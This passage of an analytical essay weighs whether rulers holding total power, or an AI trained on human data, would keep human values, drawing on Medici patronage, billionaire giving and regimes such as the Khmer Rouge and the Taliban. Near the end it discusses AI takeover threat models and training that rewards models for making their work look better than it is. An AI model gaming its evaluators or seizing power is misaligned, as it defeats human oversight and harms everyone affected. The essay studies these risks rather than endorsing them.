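The Medici, a family of bankers, dominated Florence for most of the fifteenth century without formally ruling it. Lorenzo de' Medici noted that between 1434 and 1471 they had spent 663,755 florins on buildings, charity and taxes, when a skilled builder earned roughly 50 florins a year. He thought it money well spent because it brought honour to the state. The bookseller Vespasiano da Bisticci, a friend, wrote that Lorenzo's grandfather Cosimo felt uneasy about how he had made his fortune and asked the pope what to do. The pope suggested spending 10,000 florins on the monastery of San Marco, and Cosimo spent more than 40,000. The monastery's library was open to the city's scholars, so some of the money helped people outside the family. But after the family fell from power in 1494, the new government claimed that Lorenzo had taken nearly 75,000 florins of public money.

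Shah Jahan, who ruled the Mughal empire in India from 1628 to 1658, built the Taj Mahal as a tomb for his wife Mumtaz Mahal. His court historian put the cost at 5 million rupees, and later writers have put it at about 32 million. She died in 1631 after giving birth to their fourteenth child, during a famine that, by one Dutch estimate, killed three million people in Gujarat alone. According to the court chronicle, he gave about 150,000 rupees in cash relief and cancelled nearly 7 million in taxes, though starving peasants could not have paid some of those taxes anyway. He spent 10 million on the jewelled Peacock Throne. His love for his wife is hard to doubt, but he began his reign by ordering the deaths of his brother and several other male relatives.

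Louis XIV of France danced in court ballets as a young man, played the guitar and supported Molière. He spent an estimated 65 million to 100 million livres on Versailles over half a century. His wars cost far more and left a debt of about two billion livres. During the famine of 1693–94, which the historian Marcel Lachiver thinks killed about 1.3 million people, Louis had ovens set up at the Louvre to bake cheap bread for Parisians. He may have acted out of pity or fear of a riot. On his deathbed he told his heir not to copy his taste for building or for war, and to ease the people's burdens, which he had failed to do.

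Stalin loved music, though historians can't say how much he spent on it. He listened to gramophone records at home and wrote verdicts on them. In 1941 his government gave Shostakovich a prize of 100,000 roubles, about 25 years' pay for an average worker, for a piano quintet. Five years earlier, Stalin's dislike of a Shostakovich opera had driven it off the Soviet stage. He also owned some 25,000 books and other publications, and wrote notes in the margins of several hundred.

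Kim Jong Il, who ruled North Korea from 1994 to 2011, collected at least 15,000 films and wrote a book about cinema. In 1978, while his father was still in power, his agents kidnapped the South Korean actress Choi Eun-hee and her former husband, the director Shin Sang-ok. Shin spent years in prison for trying to escape. Afterwards Kim gave him a generous budget, by Shin's account about $3 million a year, and the couple made several films before escaping in Vienna in 1986. Kim wanted better films than his own propaganda system could produce, and on tapes the couple secretly recorded, he complained that North Korean films had too many crying scenes.

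These cases are good evidence for part of the second premise, that taste, curiosity and attachment to particular people can survive great power. They are weak evidence of how often these survive, because historians of art write about patrons and not about rulers who bought only soldiers. They also contain little evidence that rulers cared about the people who paid. By his historian's figures, Shah Jahan's famine relief was about a third of what he spent on relief, the throne and the tomb together if the cancelled taxes count as a gift, and 1% if they don't.

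Strangers eventually benefited from much of this spending, but often only after the owners had died or lost power. The French Revolution opened the royal art collection to the public, and the last of the main Medici line left her family's collections to Florence because she had no heirs. A ruler who kept power forever would not have to hand anything over.

### What billionaires have given away

Billionaires have less power than kings, but their spending is better documented. Forbes estimates each year how much the 400 richest Americans have paid to charities so far, leaving out pledges and money still in the donors' own foundations. *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (2026), from Forbes's Bosnian edition, puts the total at $366 billion, or 4.4% of their wealth. The share was 4.6% in 2025 and 5% in 2024. To calculate each person's share, Forbes divides their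 gifts by the sum of those gifts and their present fortune.

| Share of wealth given away so far | Number of people | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 177 | Larry Page, Donald Trump |
| 1% to 4.99% | 138 | Jeff Bezos, Jim Walton |
| 5% to 9.99% | 38 | Steven Spielberg, Robert Kraft |
| 10% to 19.99% | 17 | Phil Knight, George Lucas |
| 20% or more | 13 | George Soros, Warren Buffett, Bill Gates |
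| Too little information | 17 | |

The median person among the 383 with a rating falls just inside the second group, so the typical member of the list has probably given less than 2%. About 45 have given nothing or almost nothing. Soros has given 74%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since some donors keep their gifts private and foundations report a year or two late.

The richest people do not give away the largest shares of their fortunes. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*, Buffett was the only one of the 12 richest Americans to have given away more than 10%. *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (John 2026) notes that the 2026 gift was less than 0.3% of Bezos's stake in Amazon. Bezos has also pledged $10 billion to his Earth Fund, which has spent about a quarter of it.

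Very rich people who promise to be generous give more than those who don't, though few keep the promise. Gates, Melinda French Gates and Buffett founded the Giving Pledge in 2010 for billionaires willing to give at least half their wealth to charity, in life or at death. The Institute for Policy Studies, an American research group that campaigns against inequality, reviewed the signers' giving in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025). It found that only one living couple among the original American signers, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half. Of 22 signers who had died, eight had met the pledge, though some estates were still unsettled.

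Rising share prices explain part of the failure. Thirty-two of the original signers were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%, to $908 billion. Collins and colleagues calculate that these signers would have to give another $367 billion to meet their promise. That implies they had already given roughly $174 billion, or 16% of their gifts and present wealth combined. The 16% is not directly comparable with the 4.4% for the Forbes list, because it includes money the signers have put into their own foundations, where about 80% of the original signers' giving went first.

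Much of the money goes to causes that help strangers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy 50 2026* (2026) lists Michael Bloomberg first among American donors in 2025, with $4.3 billion for causes including public health and climate change. Gates gave $3.7 billion to his foundation, which works on health and development. Other gifts, such as those to athletics, are closer to hobbies. Granted AI, a company that helps people find grants, calculates that the top 50 donors gave $871 million to athletics, compared with $1.5 billion to health care and medical research.

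### Compared with ordinary households

Collins and colleagues report that individuals in the United States gave a total of $392 billion to charity in 2024. This was a little under 2% of household income after tax. The Forbes 400's lifetime giving rose by $47 billion in the latest year, but this is only a rough guide to their annual giving because the people on the list change.

| | 400 richest Americans | All American households |
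|---|---|---|
| Gifts in about one year | $47 billion | $392 billion |
| Gifts as a share of total wealth | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Gifts as a share of the year's growth in wealth | about 3% | about 3% |

The household percentages use approximate Federal Reserve totals for 2024, when wealth was about $169 trillion and had grown by about $13 trillion. By these measures the richest Americans are at least as generous as everyone else, but not much more so, though they could easily afford to be. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) wrote that spending more than 1% of his fortune on himself and his family would make them no happier. He said that by giving away the rest they would "give up nothing we need or want", whereas people who put money in a collection plate go without films and dinners out.

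Buffett's reasoning is the generosity argument for rule by a few humans, applied to his own life. If most people reasoned as he did, the share given away would rise steeply with wealth. In the latest year the Forbes 400 became $1.4 trillion richer, and their lifetime giving rose by about 3% of that amount. One year is too short for a firm test, since a founder whose shares have just doubled may still be deciding what to do with the money. Such a delay could also explain why the share given away has fallen steadily since 2024.

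### Display, legitimacy and tax

A sceptic would say that even the 4.4% overstates how much the rich care about others, because they give to impress rivals, make their wealth acceptable or lower their taxes. A ruler whom nobody could challenge or tax would have much less reason to do any of these things.

The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that life at Versailles kept French nobles competing for the king's favour instead of rebelling. Cosimo de' Medici expected the Florentines to drive his family out within fifty years, but said his buildings would remain. An enemy complained that Cosimo had put the family's coat of arms even in the monks' privies.

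The recent history of the Giving Pledge is a better test, because the social reward for signing has shrunk. Asharq Al-Awsat's *لماذا تخلى مليارديرات «تعهُّد العطاء» عن خطة لوارن بافيت للتبرع بمعظم ثرواتهم؟* (2026) cites a CNN count of 96 signers in the first two years and only four in 2026. The investor Peter Thiel has urged about a dozen signers to withdraw. In Shibu's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows* (2026), the sociologist Aaron Horvath describes billionaires as feeling free to drop the "charity charade". In Kommersant's *Миллиардер, не филантроп, плейбой*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen recalls an older bargain in which a tycoon's gifts washed away his sins. He thinks the public no longer honours it.

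Randall (2026), in *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning*, reports that donations by very rich Americans were 43% higher in 2025 than in 2022, though their fortunes had grown too. If prestige were the whole explanation, giving should have fallen along with the Pledge, so prestige explains the public promise better than it explains the gifts. Some people also give, or plan to, without signing. Dario Amodei has not signed, but he and the other founders of the AI company Anthropic have said they intend to donate 80% of their shares in it. This is still only a promise, but it is of some interest here because Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI projects among the people best placed to seize power.

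Tax matters more to when and how people give than to whether they give. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar that a very rich person donates. The donor still loses at least 27 cents, so someone who cared only about money would keep the dollar. But the report also found that wealthy donors put record sums into donor-advised funds before a new law could reduce the value of their tax deduction. These accounts bring an immediate deduction and have no deadline for passing the money on. The largest foundations paid out a median of 5.1% of their assets in 2024, when the law required 5%. Foundations can defend slow spending as a way to give more later, but a median so close to the minimum suggests that the law determines how fast many of them spend.

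A ruler would get no subsidy, and for some rulers this would hardly matter. The ruler in the earlier generosity example kept a million units out of a trillion and gave away the rest. With a 73% subsidy he would have kept 270,000, so others receive more than 99.99% either way. Losing the subsidy would matter far more when someone gives a fixed share of his income, because the people he helps would receive about a quarter as much.

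### What people buy when nobody is watching

Private spending can show what people want for its own sake rather than for display. Kim's film vault and Stalin's notes in the margins of his books had almost no audience. Louis XIV married Madame de Maintenon in secret and never announced it. When Lorenzo de' Medici died, clerks valued one engraved gem cup from his collection at 10,000 florins, a hundred times as much as a large painting by Fra Angelico. He kept such things in his private rooms and showed them to favoured guests, so his pleasure in them was probably part love of beauty and part pride. These records make it hard to believe that rulers' tastes and attachments were all for show.

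Secret kindness to strangers is harder to find. None of the five rulers left a record of a large hidden gift to people he would never meet, although such gifts leave few traces. There are clear examples among billionaires. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, hid his giving for about fifteen years. Collins and colleagues note that he had given away his entire $8 billion fortune before he died. Buffett did not ask for his name on his gifts, WSOC-TV's *The Latest* reported after his death in December 2026. He and Feeney show that a rich person's concern for strangers need not depend on public recognition, but they were two of the most generous people of their generation and are not typical.

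### From a few per cent to a galaxy

The Forbes table allows a rough estimate of what an average ruler would give. If we take the middle of each band and assume 35% for the top group, the average billionaire on the list has given about 4%, and roughly 30% of that average comes from the 13 most generous people. Excluding money that goes to sport and to donors' own projects would lower the figure, and including planned bequests would raise it. A range of 1% to 5% seems reasonable for most very rich people, with a small minority far above it.

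On a linear view of value, even 4% would be a great deal, since it amounts to 800 million of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. If people used those galaxies half as well as possible, and the ruler did nothing good or bad with the rest, the future would be worth 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1. But if a cruel future is worth −1, a chance of cruelty above about 2% would make the average value negative. Habryka puts the chance that Putin has an active taste for torture at 3%.

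The estimate could be far too low. Much of a billionaire's fortune consists of shares that give him control of a company, and he may keep them for that control rather than to spend the money. A ruler would already have control, so he would not have this reason to hold on to wealth. Some people might also start giving only at sums far beyond any present fortune, as the generosity model allows, and in today's records they look the same as people who will never give.

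The estimate could also be far too high. Nearly all modern philanthropy helps people who already exist, by treating their diseases or paying for their schools, so we can't tell from the records whether any donor would want to create new people. Billionaires also differ from people who seize states, and if seizing a state selects strongly for callousness, rulers would give less.

Death also prompts some giving. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) puts bequests at $62 billion, a tenth of the total, including $3.1 billion from the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, seven years after he died. Buffett had given away about a third of his fortune by September 2026. His children now have until the end of 2034 to give away the rest, more than $156 billion. A ruler whose AI kept him alive indefinitely could put off such giving forever.

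## Regimes that suppressed family, art and pleasure

Shah Jahan and Kim Jong Il spent fortunes on things that people almost everywhere enjoy, but other rulers have forbidden such things. In the past sixty years, governments have taken children from their parents, closed private kitchens and burned musical instruments. The people who gave these orders had the same evolutionary ancestry as everyone else. These cases are the strongest historical evidence against the idea that shared human nature sets a floor on the value of a future ruled by a few people.

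Such a ban can have at least three explanations.

- *Absence*: the rulers lacked the value they suppressed.
- *Doctrine*: they had the value but ranked a doctrine above it, for themselves as well as for others.
- *Privilege*: they had the value and went on enjoying it while denying it to everyone else.

A regime might suppress family, art or pleasure because its rulers don't value them, because they put doctrine first, or because they keep them for themselves. The first explanation would count directly against the claim that rulers keep the shared core of human values. The other two are compatible with that claim, but they mean that rulers can value these things and still deny them to others. The leaders' private lives help to tell the three explanations apart, because a ruler who sincerely puts doctrine first should give up the forbidden thing himself.

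### Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists led by Pol Pot, took the capital, Phnom Penh, on 17 April 1975 and ruled until January 1979. They emptied the cities, abolished money and set almost everyone to work, mostly in the fields. Most historians think that between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's about 8 million people died from hunger, disease, overwork and execution.

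The Khmer Rouge also dismantled family life. A report to the UN Commission on Human Rights dates the practical end of private households to 1977, when everyone had to eat in communal kitchens. According to Open University teaching material, most children left home at eight to live in groups under a few officials, and the party used children to spy on adults. The Documentation Center of Cambodia's *A History of Democratic Kampuchea 1975–1979* adds that children learned to regard Angkar, the party's name for itself, as their parent. In one village, two people died for eating a honeycomb without sharing it. Elsewhere people confessed to offences such as wearing jewellery or grieving for dead relatives.

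The party also chose people's spouses. Cambodia and the United Nations later set up a tribunal, the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), to try the surviving leaders. In the ECCC's *Summary of Judgement Case 002/02* (2018), the judges found a nationwide policy of forced marriage, meant to increase the population within 10 to 15 years. Cambodian parents had traditionally arranged marriages, but the judges distinguished that custom, which relied on trust within the family, from marriages that couples accepted for fear of punishment. Militiamen watched newlyweds to make sure they had sex. DC-Cam describes mass weddings without singing, dancing or traditional clothes, after which husband and wife returned to separate work groups and could meet every seven to ten days.

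Some of this suppression had an economic purpose. The leaders thought traditional weddings wasted time that people could spend growing rice, and a ruler with AI to do the work would not have that reason to forbid them. But the ECCC judges also found that the party persecuted Buddhists and minorities to create an atheistic society without ethnic, religious or class differences, a goal that growing more rice would not have achieved.

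The leaders kept their own families. Short (2004), in *Pol Pot*, identifies the foreign minister, Ieng Sary, as Pol Pot's brother-in-law. Their wives were sisters, and both belonged to the movement. Photographs in the book show Pol Pot posing with his aides' children, and also show colleagues he later purged. DC-Cam's *Pol Pot & His Family* (2019) reproduces a 1986 photograph of him with his daughter, from his own collection. Sainsbury (1998), in *Uncertain future for the widow and daughter of a despot*, reports that his second wife and the daughter remembered him fondly. The daughter was 14 in 1998, so their affection dates from after he lost power and cannot show what he felt while he was breaking up other families, but it makes it unlikely that he was incapable of attachment.

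According to his former mentor Keng Vannsak, Pol Pot lost faith in romantic love and democracy after a beauty queen left him for a political rival (New Statesman, 2014). Vannsak was a staunch anti-communist by the time he told this story, and heartbreak is a weak explanation for a revolution. But if any of it is true, Pol Pot had loved someone before he helped build a state that treated marriage as a way to produce workers.

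Privilege therefore fits best as an explanation of the leaders' family lives, but doctrine better fits their living conditions. In April 1975 Pol Pot was living in an open bamboo hut with a sleeping mat and no furniture, according to Short. He was fighting a war at the time, so the hut is only modest evidence of how he chose to live.

### Afghanistan under the Taliban

The Taliban, an Islamist movement, have ruled most of Afghanistan twice. From 1996 to 2001 they banned musical instruments, television and girls' schools, until an American-led coalition and Afghan opponents drove them out. They returned to power in August 2021 and called only boys back to secondary school. In March 2022 they reopened the schools to older girls but closed them to those girls again within hours. They barred women from universities that December and from medical institutes in late 2024.

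Afghanistan's ban on girls' secondary schooling has continued into 2026. UNICEF estimated in March 2025 that the ban had kept 2.2 million girls out of school. Richard Bennett, the UN's special rapporteur on the country, described an institutionalised system of discrimination against women in his 2024 report. A law of August 2024 restricts music and forbids images of living beings. The morality ministry said that month that it had destroyed about 21,000 instruments in a year.

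Even the Taliban did not abolish music entirely. The ethnomusicologist John Baily found in *Can You Stop the Birds Singing?* (2001) that their first ban allowed unaccompanied religious songs, with melodies in the style of Pashtun folk music. Members of the movement evidently still enjoyed melodies, though they would not have called them music. This weakens the case that they lacked a taste for music, and it agrees with the finding by Mehr and colleagues that every society they checked has song.

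Taliban leaders disagree about girls' schooling. Suhail Shaheen, a Taliban diplomat in Qatar, said in a 2022 interview that his own daughters went to school, which looks like privilege. Sher Mohammad Abbas Stanikzai, then deputy foreign minister, publicly called for the schools to reopen in January 2025 and reportedly left the country soon afterwards. The ban comes from the supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, who rarely appears in public. Outsiders know almost nothing about his private life, but he probably believes in the ban, since he has kept it even though it has lost him foreign aid and diplomatic recognition. Only Russia had recognised his government by the end of 2025.

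### China's Cultural Revolution

Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 and called on students to destroy old ideas, culture, customs and habits. In *Mao's Last Revolution* (2006), the historians Roderick MacFarquhar and Michael Schoenhals report that student militants called Red Guards destroyed 4,922 of the 6,843 officially listed cultural sites in Beijing, most of them within two months. Officials replaced traditional opera with a handful of "model" works supervised by Mao's wife, Jiang Qing. Universities stopped admitting students for several years.

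Mao's private habits were different. He read the old dynastic histories and classical novels throughout his life, and in 1972 he gave the visiting Japanese prime minister an edition of ancient Chinese poetry. In his last years, officials secretly had performers record traditional operas for him. In *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* (1994), his doctor, Li Zhisui, described dance parties with young women. Some of Mao's former staff disputed the book, but the evidence about his reading does not depend on it. Jiang Qing's American biographer, Roxane Witke, found that she loved Greta Garbo's films and had them shown privately.

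Mao is the clearest case of privilege. He kept his taste for old literature through twenty-seven years in power, but it did nothing to protect other people's books.

The Cultural Revolution ended with Mao's death in September 1976. Four weeks later, other leaders arrested Jiang Qing and three of her allies, and in 1981 the Communist Party formally condemned the whole campaign.

### Florence and Münster

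The friar Girolamo Savonarola held no office, but he dominated the politics of Florence after the Medici fell in 1494. His young followers went from house to house collecting mirrors, cosmetics, playing cards, books and pictures, which they burned in great bonfires at the carnivals of 1497 and 1498. He lived austerely and wanted sacred art and song to replace the profane kind. In *Bonfire Songs* (1998), the musicologist Patrick Macey shows how his followers sang devotional words to popular carnival tunes. Savonarola is a good example of suppression motivated by doctrine, and his doctrine redirected the love of music without trying to extinguish it.

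In 1534 radical Protestants known as Anabaptists took over the German city of Münster. They abolished money, burned every book except the Bible and imposed polygamy. Their second leader, Jan van Leiden, crowned himself king and used religion to justify taking sixteen wives and keeping a splendid court while the besieged city starved.

| Regime | What it suppressed | How long it lasted | What ended it | What the leaders kept |
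|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge | Family meals, upbringing by parents, choice of spouse, religion | Under 4 years | Invasion by Vietnam | Their own families |
| Taliban, first period | Instruments, television, girls' schooling | 5 years | American-led invasion and Afghan opponents | Unaccompanied song |
| Taliban since 2021 | Instruments, girls' schooling after primary level | 5 years so far | Still in power | Unaccompanied song; schooling for some officials' daughters |
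| Cultural Revolution | Traditional art, books and customs | 10 years | Mao's death and the arrest of his allies | Old literature, opera, foreign films |
| Savonarola's Florence | Luxuries, profane art and song | Under 4 years | Papal pressure and local enemies | Sacred art and song |
| Anabaptist Münster | Books, money, monogamy | 16 months | A siege by the prince-bishop | Luxury and many wives |

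None of these cases is good evidence that a leader lacked ordinary human tastes and attachments. The leaders whose private lives are documented had recognisable ones, which supports the second premise. But the record is poor for the people who matter most, such as Akhundzada, and the tastes that leaders kept did little to benefit their subjects.

### How a doctrine overrides attachment

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies three features of fanatical movements: complete certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means. Together they can explain how people with ordinary feelings do terrible things to those they love. People who believe their doctrine cannot be wrong don't treat their own sympathy as a reason to doubt it. One Khmer Rouge slogan held that Angkar "cannot make mistakes". Once the doctrine classifies someone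 as an enemy, kinship or friendship no longer protects that person. And if followers believe the future of the world is at stake, almost any sacrifice seems justified to them.

Doctrines also draw strength from shared human nature. Loyalty to a group, revenge and disgust at impurity are as human as parental love, and Curry and colleagues found that societies differ over whether family or group comes first. A movement that calls its party a parent and its members brothers redirects to itself feelings that evolved for relatives, and it can then turn those feelings against the relatives.

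In 1970 a Chinese teenager, Zhang Hongbing, and his father reported Zhang's mother, Fang Zhongmou, for criticising Mao at home, and the authorities executed her. Decades later Zhang publicly confessed his guilt and visited her grave to ask forgiveness. His love for his mother had evidently survived, but it did not protect her, because at sixteen or so he had ranked it below his loyalty to Mao.

Ordinary Cambodians also kept the shared core of human nature. DC-Cam records the memories of Phin Ratha, who was ten in 1975 and repeatedly ran home from her work unit, only for her parents to send her back out of fear. Villagers told Cultural Survival, an organisation that supports indigenous peoples, that they were angry at having to eat communally on meagre rations after good harvests. The Phnom Penh Post's *Khmer Rouge tribunal turns to forced marriage* reports that some couples who were forced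 to marry stayed together and raised children, while others separated once the regime fell.

Four years may have been too short to change people deeply. According to DC-Cam, tens of thousands of children came to believe only what Angkar had told them, and some were prepared to kill their own parents. Nobody knows what their grandchildren would have wanted if the regime had lasted.

### Believers and narcissists

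A narcissist and a sincere believer can both demand total obedience. The narcissist wants admiration, so he may change his policies if people would love him more for it, and he will avoid policies that do him too much harm. The believer wants the world to conform to the doctrine whether or not anyone admires him for it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that many fanatics are willing to die for their cause, whereas people with strong dark traits are mostly self-interested.

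This difference affects what each would do with a galaxy. A self-centred ruler might want only a small court, while a believer's moral wants are more likely to grow with the space available and fill all of it. That would be very good if the doctrine favoured flourishing lives. Under something like the Taliban's rules, people would still have parents, children, friends and songs, but women, half of the population, would have little education or freedom. In the World Happiness Report for 2025, Afghans rated their lives lower than people in any other country surveyed. AI could remove the poverty that accounts for part of that, but this would not give women back their freedom.

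A universe ruled the way the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia would be much worse, and many people would prefer an empty one. Survivors struggled to stay alive, but that may not show that their lives under the regime were worth living, because many were holding on in the hope that it would fall.

Believers are also hard to bargain with. A fanatic may refuse to divide up the galaxies as the two groups in Forethought's example did, because sin or heresy in a distant galaxy offends him as much as it would next door. Psychologists call values that people will not trade for anything *sacred values*, and offering people compensation to compromise on them can make them angrier.

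One person may be both a narcissist and a believer. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the leaders of fanatical movements are almost always high in dark traits, and narcissism may lead some of them to invent a doctrine. Pol Pot is hard to classify. The Phnom Penh Post's *A small, muddled, erratic, frightened man* describes a schoolteacher in the 1950s who impressed his students with his austerity, warmth and apparent longing for social justice. Short describes a man who delighted in seeming to be what he was not, and both descriptions could be accurate.

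Habryka argues in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that fanaticism strong enough to ruin the future is incompatible with holding power. Twentieth-century history is evidence against this. Hitler set out his racial doctrine in *Mein Kampf* eight years before he became chancellor, and Lenin and Mao were committed revolutionaries long before they ruled. Fanatics can reason well about armies and rivals while refusing to reason about their doctrine.

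Fanatics are nevertheless a minority. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates very roughly that 6% to 12% of people hold fanatical views, using support for ideological violence as its main measure. It counts only three states that fanatics clearly govern, with about 2% of the world's population. None of them is close to leading in AI. However, most fanatics who came to power did so through coups or revolutions, so a future ruler who seized power by force would be more likely than a randomly chosen person to be a fanatic.

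### Whether resistance ended them

Defenders of the ranking can point out that these regimes were brief and argue that human nature makes people unwilling to go without families, music and private meals for long. The regimes in the table that interfered most with family life, in Münster and Cambodia, were among the shortest, which gives this argument some support. North Korea, which has lasted since 1948, kept families and fills public life with songs.

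But popular resistance did not directly overthrow any of these regimes, with the partial exception of Savonarola's, whose local enemies stormed his monastery in 1498. The Khmer Rouge, Münster and the first Taliban government fell to outside armies, and Mao's campaign ended when he died. In Cambodia, open revolt made things worse. DC-Cam estimates that as many as 100,000 people died in the East Zone in 1978, in battle or by execution, after some units rebelled. Failed uprisings elsewhere led to new purges.

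Resistance did help indirectly. Some of the East Zone rebels fled to Vietnam, and one of them, Heng Samrin, became head of state after the invasion. Münster fell after the carpenter Heinrich Gresbeck escaped and showed the besiegers a way in. People also resisted in private. The historian Pribble describes secret markets in the Khmer Rouge labour camps, where starving people bartered luxuries for food and medicine even though the party had tried to abolish trade.

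AI could close off all of these routes. A world ruler kept alive by AI and defended by robot soldiers would face no invasion, desertion or succession. Private resistance would also become far riskier. Suppose a family eats together in secret once a week. If informers have a one in a thousand chance of discovering each meal, the family has a 95% chance of going undetected for a year (0.999^52). If cameras and AI listeners raise the chance of discovery to one in ten, the family's chance falls to about 0.4% (0.9^52).

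As Herd argues, a ruler whom AI made secure would also lose some of the motives for repression. S-21, the Khmer Rouge's central prison, existed mainly to hold party members and soldiers whom the leaders suspected of disloyalty. The ECCC judges found that the party executed at least 11,742 of the prison's inmates. A ruler who didn't need a party would have fewer people to suspect and no officials competing to prove their zeal. Such competition made both the Khmer Rouge and the Cultural Revolution more violent. This is a reason to expect fewer purges, but not to expect a sincere believer to lift his bans.

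### Whether false doctrines survive the truth

Many of the beliefs behind these regimes were false. The Khmer Rouge tortured prisoners until they confessed to working for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam. An honest AI could have told Pol Pot that most of the confessions were false, and if he had believed it, many of the prisoners might have lived. If Habryka is right that almost everyone would want such errors corrected, a secure and well-informed ruler would abandon at least the parts of a doctrine that depend on factual mistakes.

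Other parts do not depend on such mistakes. Someone who believes that women belong at home, or that instruments distract people from God, may not be making a factual error that an AI could correct. Akhundzada has already heard objections from authorities he might be expected to respect. In December 2022 Ahmed al-Tayeb, the grand imam of al-Azhar in Cairo and one of the most senior scholars in Sunni Islam, said that the Taliban's ban on women at universities contradicted Islamic law, but the ban stayed in place.

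Failed predictions don't necessarily end a doctrine. Münster's first leader, Jan Matthys, prophesied that God's judgement would come at Easter 1534. On Easter Sunday he rode out with a few men against the besieging army, which killed him. The city then followed Jan van Leiden for another fourteen months. Because it was under siege and his doubters had good reason to keep quiet, this is better evidence about the movement than about what each person believed.

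Pol Pot lived to see the results of his rule, and in 1997 he admitted to the journalist Nate Thayer that his movement had made mistakes, but said that his conscience was clear. Other former leaders, including Ieng Sary, blamed the speed of their victory, an explanation that Short considers self-serving. They had practical reasons not to confess and may have felt more doubt than they admitted. Kaing Guek Eav, who ran S-21, became a Christian and expressed remorse at his trial, but finally asked the court to release him.

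*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics often most want their beliefs to turn out true, so they try to change the world to match the doctrine. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently hoped in part to bring about biblical predictions. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating preferences, which asks what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, because a zealot may wish to be more devout and less open to doubt. The essay imagines a theocrat who gains a superintelligence in 2040 after decades of torturing and executing people. Learning the truth would destroy everything that gave his life meaning, so an AI devoted to his interests might make his religion come true instead.

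According to the same essay, the survey about creating a hell counted only people who agreed with one of three proposals to make the wicked suffer forever, separately chose "forever" as the right length of punishment, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% met this standard for the proposal to create hell, compared with 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The British and Chinese samples were largely non-religious, so wanting a hell does not seem to require belief in God. The researchers excluded about two-thirds of the 3,082 participants, and answers to strange hypothetical questions are unreliable. People who wanted hell also scored somewhat higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). Random answers would not produce that pattern, but a tendency to agree with any survey statement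 might.

The Japanese officer Hiroo Onoda did change his mind when he got better information. He went on fighting in the Philippine jungle until 1974 because he took the leaflets and newspapers announcing Japan's surrender for enemy tricks. He stopped when his former commander flew in and read him an order ending his duty. The leaflets had reported the same facts, but he trusted his commander, and nobody had asked him to give up his belief in duty.

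## Whether an AI trained on human data would share human values

Shah Jahan, Stalin and Pol Pot were born with human wants. An AI starts without them, but it learns from an enormous body of writing in which people describe what they love, fear and regret. The ranking's fourth premise is that a misaligned AI would bring about good lives only by accident. Whether that is true depends on how much of human nature an AI acquires through training, and how much would remain in one whose training had failed badly enough for it to take over.

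### How a model acquires its dispositions

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model predicts the next word of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal settings to make the actual next word more likely. Repeating this over a vast amount of writing strengthens whatever improves prediction. A model will better predict how a mother ends a letter to her son at sea if it represents that she misses him, and it will better predict a torturer's memoir if it represents what the torturer enjoyed. Pretraining therefore gives a model concepts for nearly everything in the shared core, and also for revenge, cruelty and ethnocentrism, without training it to prefer some to others.

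At this point the model can continue text in almost anyone's voice. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the next stage as teaching it to play one character, an "AI Assistant" who is helpful, honest and harmless. Developers train it with example conversations, with rewards from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, and against a written description of how the assistant should behave. Human values can enter here as habits of conduct, such as patience and concern for the person asking. But the training rewards whatever looks good to the judges. Davidson sees a risk that as AI systems surpass people, developers will increasingly reward them for making their work seem better than it is.

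The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program scores automatically, such as fixing a software fault or playing a game. The training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score, and nobody checks whether that behaviour was kind. Human values are most likely to give way at this stage to drives that merely get tasks done. Davidson expects such tasks to supply a very large share of future training because developers are running out of internet text. Developers might add training in kindness at the end, but he is unsure whether putting it last would make up for how little of it there was.

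Davidson expects AI systems in counselling, care and education to get a lot of training in kindness, and those in engineering, logistics and research to get little. This weakens the hope that a misaligned AI would be gentle, since a system that runs research or supply chains is better placed to seize power than one that comforts patients. He suggests training an AI software engineer inside a virtual company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes get feedback on how it treated them.

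### Knowing about love and being moved by it

A model can represent a value in great detail without the value influencing what it does. Similarly, a con man may understand loneliness better than his victims do and have no wish to relieve it.

Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, the ability to work out what someone else feels, from *affective empathy*, sharing that feeling. Pretraining rewards something like cognitive empathy, but it is much less clear whether any stage of training produces affective empathy. A mind with only cognitive empathy would resemble the charming but loveless psychopaths Cleckley described.

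Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, thinks AI systems will almost certainly have cognitive empathy, because it is useful. In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he accepts that they may lack affective empathy, but doubts that this matters much for whether they would want to create good lives. He offers anecdotal evidence, which he admits is anecdotal, that utilitarianism seems to be more common among autistic people, whom researchers describe as having less affective empathy. Utilitarianism is the view that we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible.

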